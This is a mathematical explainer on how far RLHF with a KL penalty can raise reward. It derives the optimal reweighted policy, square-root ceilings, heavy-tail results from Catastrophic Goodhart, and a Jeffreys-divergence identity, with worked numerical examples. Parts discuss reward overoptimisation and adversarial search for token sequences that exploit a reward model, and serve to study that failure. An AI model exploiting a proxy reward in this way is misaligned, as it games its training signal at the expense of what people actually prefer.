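# Theoretical limits on how much RLHF can raise reward

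## What RLHF optimises and what perfect optimisation would produce

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements of the model's responses, train a second model to turn those judgements into a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher on average. They also penalise movement away from the starting model, because optimising the score without a penalty tends to produce repetitive or incoherent text. The penalty limits how far the score can rise. This limit depends on the starting model, the score and how much movement is allowed, and much of it follows from elementary probability.

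### From comparisons to a reward

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes an early version of RLHF for text, built at OpenAI. People picked the best of four continuations of a passage, a reward model learned to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning tuned GPT-2 against the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used the same scheme to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on these with supervised learning. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings.

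A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). For each pair in a ranking, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other, training minimises

−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The difference between two rewards is therefore the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of preference and a gap of 2 to 88%. Adding a constant to every reward does not change this loss, so only differences between rewards carry information. The scale still matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the later optimisation as halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's output, so gains can be read in standard deviations.

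In the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts probability towards those that scored well. Ouyang and colleagues treat the whole response as one action with one reward. The language model is called a *policy* in this role because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The base policy, π0, is the model at the start of this stage. For InstructGPT, π0 is GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning.

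### The charge for drift

The expected reward of a policy π, E_π[r], is the average of r(x, y) when prompts come from the training distribution and responses come from π. The reward gain is E_π[r] − E_π0[r].

Maximising expected reward alone has a trivial and useless solution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the best policy would put all its probability on the single response with the highest reward. This would happen even with a flawless reward, because the objective does not reward variety.

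RLHF prevents the collapse with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base. For one prompt,

KL(π‖π0) = Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/π0(y)).

The divergence is the average, over responses sampled from π, of the log ratio of each response's probability under π to its probability under π0. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. At 1 nat, a typical response from π is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable under π as under π0. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, and it is infinite if π ever gives a response to which π0 assigns probability zero. The log ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), so developers can penalise drift token by token, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

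RLHF penalises KL(π‖π0), which is a different quantity from KL(π0‖π). The literature has no settled names for the two. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses "reverse" for the one RLHF penalises, while *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) uses "forward".

Ziegler and colleagues gave practical reasons for measuring drift with KL. The penalty keeps some randomness in the output, holds the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid, and, in their style tasks, preserves coherence and topic, which the labellers were not asked to judge. Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat KL as a proxy for how much of the base model's general ability survives, but it is a rough one. Ouyang and colleagues saw performance fall on several public benchmarks despite the penalty, including reading comprehension and French-to-English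 translation. They greatly reduced these drops by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. The penalty counts drift only on the prompts used in training.

### The objective and its exact solution

With a weight λ > 0 on the divergence, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r] − λ KL(π‖π0).

The weight λ is the amount of reward the objective subtracts for each nat of KL divergence. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the same objective underlies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where r comes from a correctness check instead of a model of human preference.

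The problem has an exact solution, and the derivation takes a few lines. Fix a prompt. Any reward can be written as r(y) = λ ln exp(r(y)/λ), and putting this into J merges the two terms:

J(π) = −λ Σ_y π(y) ln( π(y) / (π0(y) exp(r(y)/λ)) ).

The sum looks like a KL divergence from π to the weights π0(y) exp(r(y)/λ), except that those weights need not add up to 1. Their total is the partition function,

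Z = Σ_y π0(y) exp(r(y)/λ),

which is the average of exp(r/λ) under the base policy. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

π_λ(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.

Replacing the weights by Z π_λ(y) and taking ln Z out of the sum leaves

J(π) = λ ln Z − λ KL(π‖π_λ).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so π_λ is the only maximiser, and the maximum of J is λ ln Z. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, which requires only that Z be finite. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. The first method has the advantage of also showing that any other policy π falls short of the maximum by exactly λ KL(π‖π_λ).

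So the optimal policy reweights the base policy, multiplying each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A response that the base policy could not give still has zero probability, whatever the value of λ. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the evidence. A very large λ leaves the base policy almost unchanged. As λ shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the base policy supports, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

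A small example makes the formula concrete. Suppose that for some prompt the base policy gives a good response, with reward 1, 10% of the time, and a bad response, with reward 0, the other 90%. (There may be thousands of good responses. They all get the same factor, so they can count as one.) Set λ = 0.5. The factor for a good response is exp(1/0.5) = 7.389 and for a bad one it is 1, so

Z = 0.1 × 7.389 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.639.

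The optimal policy gives a good response with probability 0.739/1.639, or 45.1%. The reward gain is 0.351. The drift is 0.451 ln(0.451/0.1) + 0.549 ln(0.549/0.9) = 0.408 nats.

Stopping at 45% may look timid when the good response is there for the taking. But a policy that always gave it would sit ln 10 = 2.303 nats from the base, and at 0.5 per nat its score on J would be 1 − 1.151 = −0.151. The untouched base policy scores 0.1 and π_λ scores 0.247. Cheaper drift changes the answer:

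| λ | Good responses | Reward gain | KL(π_λ‖π0), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.132 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 0.351 | 0.408 |
| 0.25 | 85.8% | 0.758 | 1.584 |
| towards 0 | 100% | 0.900 | 2.303 |

These figures describe perfect optimisation, which real training only approximates. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* acknowledges that PPO and its relative GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) optimise surrogates for J. Korbak and colleagues point out that a network of a given size may be unable to represent π_λ.

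### A price on drift or a budget for it

Drift can also be limited directly by maximising E_π[r] subject to KL(π‖π0) ≤ Δ, for a fixed Δ. This problem has the same solutions as the penalised one. Suppose the optimal policy π_λ has a KL of Δ nats. Any other policy with a KL of at most Δ has no larger a penalty, so if it also had a higher expected reward, it would score higher than π_λ on J, which is impossible because π_λ maximises J. Each π_λ therefore solves the constrained problem for one value of Δ, and decreasing λ traces the reward–KL frontier, the curve of the highest expected reward reachable at each level of drift. In the example, a cap of 0.408 nats gives the same policy as λ = 0.5. Raising the cap above 2.303 nats has no effect, because the expected reward is already at its maximum.

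Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. Perfect optimisation of one fixed reward would remove this variation. In some experiments they therefore kept the KL near a target by adjusting the penalty's weight during training, raising it when the measured KL was above the target and lowering it when below, by at most 2% per step. Their targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text, over continuations of 24 tokens. A cruder method is to stop training when the KL reaches a threshold, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often change little in comparison.

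With many prompts, the cap can apply to each prompt or to the average over prompts. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) caps each prompt separately. The solution is again a reweighted base policy, but the λ at which the policy reaches the cap differs from prompt to prompt. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) caps the average, so a single λ applies to all prompts.

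The reason is an argument about exchange. The definition of π_λ gives KL(π_λ‖π0) = E_πλ[r]/λ − ln Z, and the derivative of ln Z with respect to 1/λ is E_πλ[r]. It follows that a small extra amount of drift buys λ times as much reward:

dE_πλ[r] = λ dKL(π_λ‖π0).

If one prompt had a λ of 0.6 and an equally common one had a λ of 0.4, moving a little KL from the second to the first would raise the average reward without raising the average KL. Such gains disappear only when the two λs are equal.

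The saving can be large. Suppose the running example also includes a second, equally common prompt on which the base policy already gives a good response 90% of the time. At λ = 0.5 for both, the hard prompt uses 0.408 nats and the easy one 0.061, an average of 0.234, and the average gain is 0.218. If each prompt is instead capped at 0.234 nats, the easy prompt reaches 100% good responses after 0.105 nats and the rest of its allowance goes unused, while the hard prompt reaches only 35.5%. The average gain falls to 0.177. A penalty with one fixed λ, the usual form in RLHF, produces the better allocation automatically.

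### Selection without training, and two kinds of reward

Best-of-n raises the reward without changing the model's weights. It draws n independent responses from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. The resulting policy is the same as the base policy when n = 1. With n = 4 in the running example, it gives a good response when at least one of the four draws is good, which happens 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4% of the time. Best-of-n has no λ, but n implicitly limits how far the resulting policy drifts from the base policy. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) cites the bound KL ≤ ln n. Each answer requires n generations at inference time.

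The analysis so far takes the reward r as given, and the formula for π_λ holds even if r is a bad one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues follow earlier work in separating the gold reward, which would reflect people's preferences perfectly, from the proxy reward, the learned score that training raises. The two may not match. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers whose judgements were not used in training, the models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so some of the error arises because there is no single correct preference to predict. A policy can gain on the proxy reward while it stalls or loses on the gold reward, a failure known as reward overoptimisation.

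In principle, developers can calculate before training the largest possible gain for a given base policy, reward and allowance of drift, because π_λ depends only on π0, r and λ, which they already have. But the calculation requires Z, a sum over every possible response. For the 24-token continuations of Ziegler and colleagues, with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the sum has more than 10^112 terms for each prompt.

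## Theorems that bound the gain from above

The reward gain can be bounded without computing Z, which has too many terms to sum. The bound instead uses a number σ that describes how widely rewards vary across responses from the base policy π0. If the tails of this reward distribution are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy π can gain more than √(2σ² KL(π‖π0)), so doubling the bound requires four times the KL divergence.

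### A pattern in training curves

The square root appeared in experiments before anyone derived it for RLHF. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran RLHF on language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They set λ to 0.001, and the KL typically stayed under 100 nats, which kept the penalty subtracted from the reward below 0.1. The training curves of reward against √KL(π‖π0) were roughly straight, and curves for models of different sizes were roughly parallel if the same reward model was used to train and score them all.

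Bai and colleagues explain the √KL relationship by considering a policy that training has moved a small distance ε from the base policy. The base policy was not at a maximum of the reward, so the reward changes in proportion to ε. The KL is zero at the base policy and positive everywhere else, so it grows in proportion to ε². The change in reward is therefore proportional to √KL. They inferred that most of RLHF takes place in this region of small changes. That looks doubtful for whole responses, because at 20 nats, well inside the range they mention, a typical response is almost 500 million times as probable under the trained policy as under the base policy. However, small changes at each of several hundred tokens could add up to that much.

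They also offered a "bolder" guess, that the straight line might be an upper bound on the reward at each KL.

### Deriving the ceiling

In 2024, Mroueh proved a square-root ceiling for a large class of rewards, to explain the lines that Bai and colleagues observed and the curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton later fitted in the same coordinate. Mroueh published the work with Apoorva Nitsure in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The ceiling's height is set by σ, not fitted to training data, so the observed lines may lie well below it.

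The proof starts from a fact that also gives the solution of the RLHF objective: no policy scores higher on J than λ ln Z. Information theorists know this as the Donsker–Varadhan formula and usually write it as

KL(π‖π0) = sup_h { E_π[h] − ln E_π0[exp(h)] },

where the supremum runs over functions h of the response. Any particular h therefore gives a lower bound on the KL. Let μ0 be the mean reward under the base policy, let t be any positive number, and take h = t(r − μ0). Rearranging gives

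t(E_π[r] − μ0) ≤ KL(π‖π0) + ψ(t), with ψ(t) = ln E_π0[exp(t(r − μ0))].

The function ψ depends only on the base policy and the reward. It is zero if every response scores the same, and it grows quickly if the base policy occasionally produces very high rewards. For a normal distribution with variance σ², ψ(t) is exactly σ²t²/2. A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ² if ψ(t) is at most σ²t²/2 for every t. Putting this limit into the inequality and dividing by t leaves

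gain ≤ KL(π‖π0)/t + σ²t/2.

The inequality holds for every positive t, so the best ceiling comes from the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. Raising t shrinks the KL term and enlarges the other. They balance at t = √(2KL/σ²), where each equals √(σ²KL/2), and their sum is the bound:

E_π[r] − E_π0[r] ≤ √(2σ² KL(π‖π0)).

With many prompts, averaging the inequality over prompts before choosing t gives the same bound for the average gain and the average KL, and σ² can be its average over prompts. The bound depends on how much rewards vary among responses to the same prompt. Differences in difficulty between prompts do not increase the possible gain, because the policy does not affect which prompts it receives.

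The proof is shorter when rewards are bounded. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of responses. If no reward exceeds B in absolute value, the gain is at most 2B times this distance, and Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to √(KL/2). Together these give a bound of √(2B² KL), the same formula with B in place of σ. Shifting a reward between 0 and b to lie between −b/2 and b/2 leaves the gain unchanged and gives B = b/2. Mroueh considers bounded rewards unrealistic for RLHF because reward models usually end in a linear layer with unbounded output. Bounded rewards are realistic for a correctness check that awards 0 or 1, where σ = 1/2 always works.

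### How close the ceiling comes to the true maximum

The running example has such a reward. At λ = 0.5, the optimal policy gains 0.351 at a KL of 0.408 nats. The ceiling with σ = 1/2 is √(0.5 × 0.408) = 0.451, which overstates the best possible gain at that KL by about 29%. At a KL of ln 10 = 2.303 nats, every response from the optimal policy is good and the gain is 0.9, the most any policy can achieve in this example. The ceiling there is 1.073, which is above that maximum and therefore uninformative.

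Part of the slack comes from σ. The value 1/2 is safe for every reward between 0 and 1, however the base policy distributes it. For the base policy's 10–90 split between good and bad responses, the smallest valid σ² is 0.182, which makes σ about 0.427. The sharper value brings the ceiling much closer:

| KL(π‖π0), nats | Best possible gain | Ceiling, σ = 0.5 | Ceiling, σ = 0.427 |
|---|---|---|---|
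| 0.073 | 0.132 | 0.192 | 0.163 |
| 0.408 | 0.351 | 0.451 | 0.385 |
| 1.758 | 0.800 | 0.937 | 0.800 |
| 2.303 | 0.900 | 1.073 | 0.916 |

At 1.758 nats, where the optimal policy gives a good response 90% of the time, the sharper ceiling and the true maximum coincide.

If rewards under the base policy follow a normal distribution, the square-root bound coincides with the reward–KL frontier everywhere. Reweighting a normal distribution by exp(r/λ) raises its mean by σ²/λ and leaves its variance unchanged, at a KL of σ²/(2λ²). Substituting that KL into the bound also gives σ²/λ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the bound as non-achievable and claim that their exact expression for the gain, which uses the Jeffreys divergence, disproves √KL scaling. The normal distribution is a counterexample to both statements if they are meant generally, though the Jeffreys expression allows frontiers of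 other shapes, such as the one in the table. A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its rewards are never exactly normal, but they can be close enough for the bound to be nearly exact over a wide range of KL.

A tighter ceiling is sometimes available to someone who also knows how rewards vary under the aligned policy. Mroueh derives it with the Rényi divergence, a family of divergences with an order α:

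D_α(π‖π0) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ_y π(y)^α π0(y)^(1−α).

As α approaches 1, this becomes KL(π‖π0). If the reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ² under the base policy and σ_π² under π, then for every α between 0 and 1

gain ≤ √( 2((1 − α)σ_π² + ασ²) D_α(π‖π0)/α ).

The bound reduces to the original as α approaches 1, and to √(2σ_π² KL(π0‖π)), with the divergence reversed, as α approaches 0. The smaller of the two applies. In the example at λ = 0.5, KL(π0‖π) is 0.294 nats and σ_π = 1/2 is valid because the reward lies between 0 and 1, so the ceiling falls from 0.451 to 0.383. To use this version for an unbounded reward, developers must know the reward's tails under π, so it is better suited to checking a trained policy than to forecasting the result of training.

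### What can move the ceiling

Mroueh remarks that no better algorithm can exceed the bound. The proof covers every policy π with a finite KL from the base, whether π comes from PPO, best-of-n or a method not yet invented. A better algorithm can only close the gap between the reward that training achieves and the bound at a given KL. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) states the same kind of limit for a softened best-of-n, whose temperature setting moves it between the base policy and ordinary best-of-n.

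At a fixed KL, then, the ceiling moves only if the distribution of rewards under the base policy changes. Multiplying every reward by 2 doubles the ceiling but improves no response, so the comparison makes sense only on a fixed reward scale. On such a scale, a base policy that occasionally writes excellent responses has more room to gain than one whose responses all score about the same. Mroueh suggests aiming for a base policy whose rewards have fatter tails than a normal distribution, and gives the bound for one such class. A reward is sub-gamma with parameters σ² and c if

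ψ(t) ≤ σ²t² / (2(1 − ct)) for 0 < t < 1/c.

The earlier argument then gives gain ≤ KL/t + σ²t/(2(1 − ct)). Writing 1/t as c + u turns the right-hand side into c KL + u KL + σ²/(2u), and choosing the best u gives

gain ≤ √(2σ² KL(π‖π0)) + c KL(π‖π0).

The extra term grows in direct proportion to the KL and eventually dominates. For example, if rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, then σ = 1 and c = 1 are valid, and the ceiling at 8 nats is 4 + 8 = 12. The best possible gain at that KL is about 10.4, compared with 4 for normal rewards of the same variance.

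With still heavier tails, the gain has no upper bound. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential function of x. Then ψ(t) is infinite for every positive t, so the proof gives no bound. They show that if rewards under the base policy are heavy-tailed, a policy can have arbitrarily high expected reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

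Kwa and colleagues construct a policy that raises the probability of rewards above a distant threshold x to roughly a constant divided by x. Suppose the base policy exceeds x with probability exp(−√x), and the new policy exceeds 1,000,000 once in every 100,000 responses. The expected reward rises by about 10. The base policy produces such rewards with probability e^(−1000), so each of these responses has a log ratio of nearly 1,000, but they are so rare that the KL is only about 0.01 nats. Moving the threshold to 100,000,000 and reducing the frequency to one in 10,000,000 gives the same gain with a KL of about 0.001 nats. By contrast, they prove that when the tails are light, a limit on KL always limits the expected reward, and the gain shrinks to zero along with the KL.

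Capping a Rényi divergence of order above 1, instead of KL, can restore a finite limit on the gain when rewards are heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rewards whose probability of exceeding x falls at least about as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ) for some constant K. Sub-Gaussian rewards have θ = 2, and values below 1 cover heavy tails such as the one just described, which has θ = 1/2. These divergences put much more weight than KL on responses whose probability has risen by a huge factor. In the example with the threshold at 1,000,000, the KL is about 0.01 nats and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 977. The guarantee does not carry over to ordinary RLHF, which penalises KL.

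### Whether anyone can compute the bound

Monteiro Paes and colleagues raise three objections to the square-root bound. It gives only an upper limit on the gain, it assumes a sub-Gaussian reward, and nobody can compute it because the optimal policy is unavailable. The last objection depends on how the bound is stated. They state it for the optimal policy at a given λ, with KL(π_λ‖π0) under the square root, and computing that KL exactly does require averages under π_λ or an estimate of Z.

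Every policy with KL(π‖π0) ≤ Δ gains at most √(2σ²Δ). Developers choose the KL budget Δ, so if they know σ, they can calculate this ceiling before training. Ziegler and colleagues used KL targets of 6 and 10 nats. If σ were 1 for their rescaled rewards, the ceilings would be 3.5 and 4.5 standard deviations.

The bound also applies to an existing policy. Developers can sample from it, average the log ratios to estimate its KL from the base, and compare its gain with the ceiling at that KL. A gain averaged over finitely many responses may exceed the ceiling by chance, and Mroueh gives a version of the bound that allows for this.

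A looser limit can be computed from λ without knowing the KL divergence. The optimal policy scores at least as high on J as the base policy, so its gain is at least λ KL(π_λ‖π0). Combining this with the square-root bound gives KL(π_λ‖π0) ≤ 2σ²/λ² and a gain of at most 2σ²/λ. For normal rewards, this limit is twice the true gain. In the running example at λ = 0.5, it is 0.728 even with the sharper σ, while the true gain is 0.351.

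The penalised objective J(π) also has a ceiling. Subtracting λ KL from the square-root bound and maximising over the KL shows that J(π) is at most μ0 + σ²/(2λ) for every policy. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) derives the same sub-Gaussian bound and uses it to narrow the search for a suitable penalty weight. If the mean reward μ0 under the base policy is negative, J(π) can't be positive for any policy once λ exceeds σ²/(2|μ0|), so the search can stop at that value, assuming σ is known.

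### Finding σ

For a fixed budget or a measured KL, σ is the only unknown. If the reward is a correctness check, σ is at most 1/2 and doesn't need to be estimated. Developers using a learned reward model would have to estimate it from samples. The smallest σ² that makes the ceiling valid is the largest value of 2ψ(t)/t² over all positive t. To estimate it, developers could draw responses from the base policy, score them, replace the average inside ψ with the sample average, and search over t.

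As t approaches zero, 2ψ(t)/t² approaches the variance of the reward, so σ is at least the standard deviation. Using the standard deviation itself as σ can give a false upper bound. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.3, which would limit the gain at 0.408 nats to 0.271, but the optimal policy gains 0.351.

At larger t, a few of the highest rewards dominate the average of exp(t(r − μ0)), and a sample may not contain them. Even in the running example, 20 draws from the base policy have a 12% chance of including no good response, in which case the estimate of σ is zero. Rarer responses can cause larger errors. Suppose rewards look normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that one response in a million scores 100. A sample of 10,000 misses that response 99% of the time, and the estimate of σ is then about 1. A policy that gave that response 10% of the time would have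 a KL divergence of 1.06 nats from the base policy. The estimated ceiling on its gain would be about 1.5, but its actual gain would be about 10.

No finite sample can confirm that rewards are sub-Gaussian, because every finite sample has a largest value and so looks sub-Gaussian. Strictly, the assumption holds for every language model with a length limit, since a finite set of responses has a highest and a lowest reward. But the σ this guarantees is half the distance between those two rewards, and nobody knows either one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues face a related difficulty when they estimate the exact gain from samples. At small λ, high-reward responses dominate the average and the estimates converge slowly.

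Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed rewards. They generated 16,000 short texts of up to 133 tokens with Llama 7B-chat and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The rewards looked approximately normal, with no sign of heavy tails. They then scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with the same reward model. These rewards had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and a plot against an exponential distribution showed an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimator, which infers the thickness of a tail from the largest observations, was consistent with a light tail, and they call the overall result ambiguous. So a σ measured under one base policy may be wrong for another, even with the same reward model. Kwa and colleagues put more weight on the Llama texts, which is reasonable because RLHF doesn't start from random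 tokens in practice.

Because sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, they also used an adversarial search algorithm to look for high-reward token sequences directly. The best sequence scored about 2.2, against a mean of about 0.3 for Llama's ordinary output, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. This makes it less likely that a policy could exploit that reward model at a small KL divergence. However, the search covered only sequences of 133 tokens, and it optimised the reward alone, so it could have missed a high-reward sequence that Llama is much more likely to write.

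## Exact expressions for the gain and the policy nobody can observe

Under perfect optimisation, the reward gain exactly equals λ times the Jeffreys divergence between the base policy π0 and the optimal policy π_λ. The Jeffreys divergence is the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. This result is the first theorem in a 2026 paper by Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple. Unlike the square-root upper bound on the gain, the formula holds without a sub-Gaussian assumption. Calculating the gain this way requires π_λ, which developers do not have.

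### The gain as a Jeffreys divergence

The proof starts from the formula for the optimal policy, π_λ(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/λ)/Z, and solves it for the reward. Dividing by π0(y) and taking logarithms gives

ln(π_λ(y)/π0(y)) = r(y)/λ − ln Z,

and therefore

r(y) = λ ln(π_λ(y)/π0(y)) + λ ln Z.

Up to a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt, the reward is λ times the log ratio of the response's probabilities under the two policies. The next step is to average this equation twice. Over responses from π_λ, the average log ratio is KL(π_λ‖π0) by definition, so

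E_πλ[r] = λ KL(π_λ‖π0) + λ ln Z.

Over responses from π0, the log ratio is upside down compared with the one in KL(π0‖π_λ), so the divergence enters with a minus sign:

E_π0[r] = −λ KL(π0‖π_λ) + λ ln Z.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes ln Z, the term that nobody can compute exactly, and leaves

E_πλ[r] − E_π0[r] = λ [KL(π_λ‖π0) + KL(π0‖π_λ)].

In the running example at λ = 0.5, the two divergences are 0.408 and 0.294 nats. They sum to 0.702, and half of that is 0.351, which matches the gain from 10% to 45.1% good responses.

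In the formula, the term λ KL(π_λ‖π0) is the penalty that the RLHF objective J subtracts, here 0.204. The term λ KL(π0‖π_λ) is how much higher π_λ scores on J than the base policy, here 0.247 − 0.1 = 0.147. So the penalty cancels a little over half of the gain, and the rest is net improvement.

In the example, KL(π_λ‖π0) cannot exceed ln 10 = 2.303 nats, the divergence of a policy that gives only good responses. KL(π0‖π_λ) grows without bound as λ shrinks, because bad responses become ever rarer under π_λ while the base policy still gives them 90% of the time. At λ = 0.1 the two divergences are 2.298 and 6.698 nats, and λ times their sum is 0.900. As λ goes to zero, the Jeffreys divergence goes to infinity, but λ times the divergence approaches the largest gain the reward allows.

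The identity holds for each prompt separately, so when all prompts share the same λ, the average gain is λ times the average Jeffreys divergence.

### The same identity in learning theory

The result predates its application to language models in 2026. *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization* (2022) studies how to choose a model from training data by finding the distribution over models that minimises the expected training loss plus λ times the KL divergence from a reference distribution. The solution multiplies the reference probability of each model by exp(−loss/λ) and normalises. One corollary states that the expected loss is lower under the solution than under the reference distribution by λ times the Jeffreys divergence between them. Replacing models with responses and minus the loss with the reward gives the theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, whose proof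 takes the same steps.

A year earlier, Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2021) gave a related result in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information*. Their algorithm draws a model at random, with probability proportional to a prior times exp(−α × training loss), where α corresponds to 1/λ. They proved that its generalisation error, the expected loss on fresh data minus the expected loss on the training data, equals a Jeffreys divergence divided by α. This divergence compares the true joint distribution of model and training data with the one they would have if they were independent but each kept its own distribution. RLHF instead compares the tilted policy with a fixed base policy, so neither theorem is a restatement of the other, although both rely on a log probability that is linear in the loss.

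Aminian and colleagues also showed that an exact expression can reveal that error falls faster than a bound guarantees. When estimating a mean with squared loss, their formula gives a generalisation error that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, while an earlier information-theoretic bound shrinks only as 1/√n.

For harder tasks they combined the exact expression with a square-root bound, and the same combination works for RLHF. Let C be any number no larger than the ratio KL(π0‖π_λ)/KL(π_λ‖π0). The Jeffreys identity then makes the gain at least λ(1 + C) KL(π_λ‖π0), while the square-root bound limits the square of the gain to 2σ² KL(π_λ‖π0). Together they give

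gain ≤ 2σ² / (λ(1 + C)).

Setting C = 0 is always valid and gives the earlier limit of 2σ²/λ. For normally distributed rewards the two divergences are equal, so C = 1 and the limit is exact. In the running example C can be as high as 0.72, which lowers the limit from 0.728 to 0.423; the true gain is 0.351. Improving the limit requires some knowledge of the ratio, and the exact ratio again involves π_λ.

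### The gain as accumulated variance

Another way to write the gain shows how it builds up as the penalty weakens. Let t = 1/λ measure the strength of the reweighting, so that t = 0 is the base policy. In terms of the function ψ(t) = ln E_π0[exp(t(r − μ0))] from the proof of the square-root bound, ln Z = ψ(t) + tμ0. *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization* works out the derivatives of ln Z. Translated to rewards, the first two are

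ψ′(t) = E_πλ[r] − μ0 and ψ″(t) = Var_πλ(r).

So ψ′ is the gain, and it grows at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current optimal policy. Write V(s) for that variance when the penalty weight is 1/s. Because the gain is zero at t = 0,

gain = ∫₀^(1/λ) V(s) ds.

The two KL divergences are weighted versions of the same integral:

KL(π_λ‖π0) = ∫₀^(1/λ) s V(s) ds,

KL(π0‖π_λ) = ∫₀^(1/λ) (1/λ − s) V(s) ds.

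When these two are added, s cancels and 1/λ times the gain remains, which proves the Jeffreys identity a second time. The penalised divergence KL(π_λ‖π0) puts most weight on the end of the path, so it is the larger of the two if the variance rises as the policy moves away from the base. The two divergences are equal if the variance stays constant.

A variance cannot be negative, so the gain of the optimal policy never falls as λ decreases, and it strictly rises unless every response has the same reward. The variance can rise or fall. In the running example it starts at 0.09 and rises to a maximum of 0.25 at λ = 1/ln 9 = 0.455, where the optimal policy gives good responses half the time. Below that λ it falls towards zero. If the base policy gives good responses at least half the time, the variance falls from the start. If good responses are rare, the gain stays small until the penalty is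 quite weak. With one good response in a thousand, for example, the variance doesn't peak until λ = 0.145.

Near the base policy, V(s) has barely changed from Var_π0(r), the variance of the reward under the base policy. The integrals then give a gain of about Var_π0(r)/λ at a divergence of about Var_π0(r)/(2λ²). Eliminating λ leaves

gain ≈ √(2 Var_π0(r) KL(π_λ‖π0)).

Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, derive a more general version for reasoning models. They tilt a policy by a score h and measure the change in another quantity V at a small KL budget δ. The change is √(2δ) Cov(V, h)/√Var(h), with an error of order δ. When V and h are both the reward, this gives the formula above. The expansion also gives the constant missing from the √KL argument of Bai and colleagues. For the best possible policy, that constant is √2 times the standard deviation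 of the reward under the base policy.

The next term of the expansion depends on the skewness of the reward. If κ₃ is the third central moment under the base policy, then

gain ≈ √(2 Var_π0(r) KL) + κ₃ KL / (3 Var_π0(r)).

In the example, κ₃ = 0.072. At 0.073 nats, the leading term is 0.115 and the two terms together give 0.135, close to the true gain of 0.132. At 0.408 nats, the leading term is 0.271, the two terms together give 0.380, and the true gain is 0.351. When rewards are skewed upwards, as they are whenever good responses are rare, the optimal policy gains more than the leading term, so a ceiling that uses the standard deviation as σ can be too low.

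### Whether the identity rules out square-root scaling

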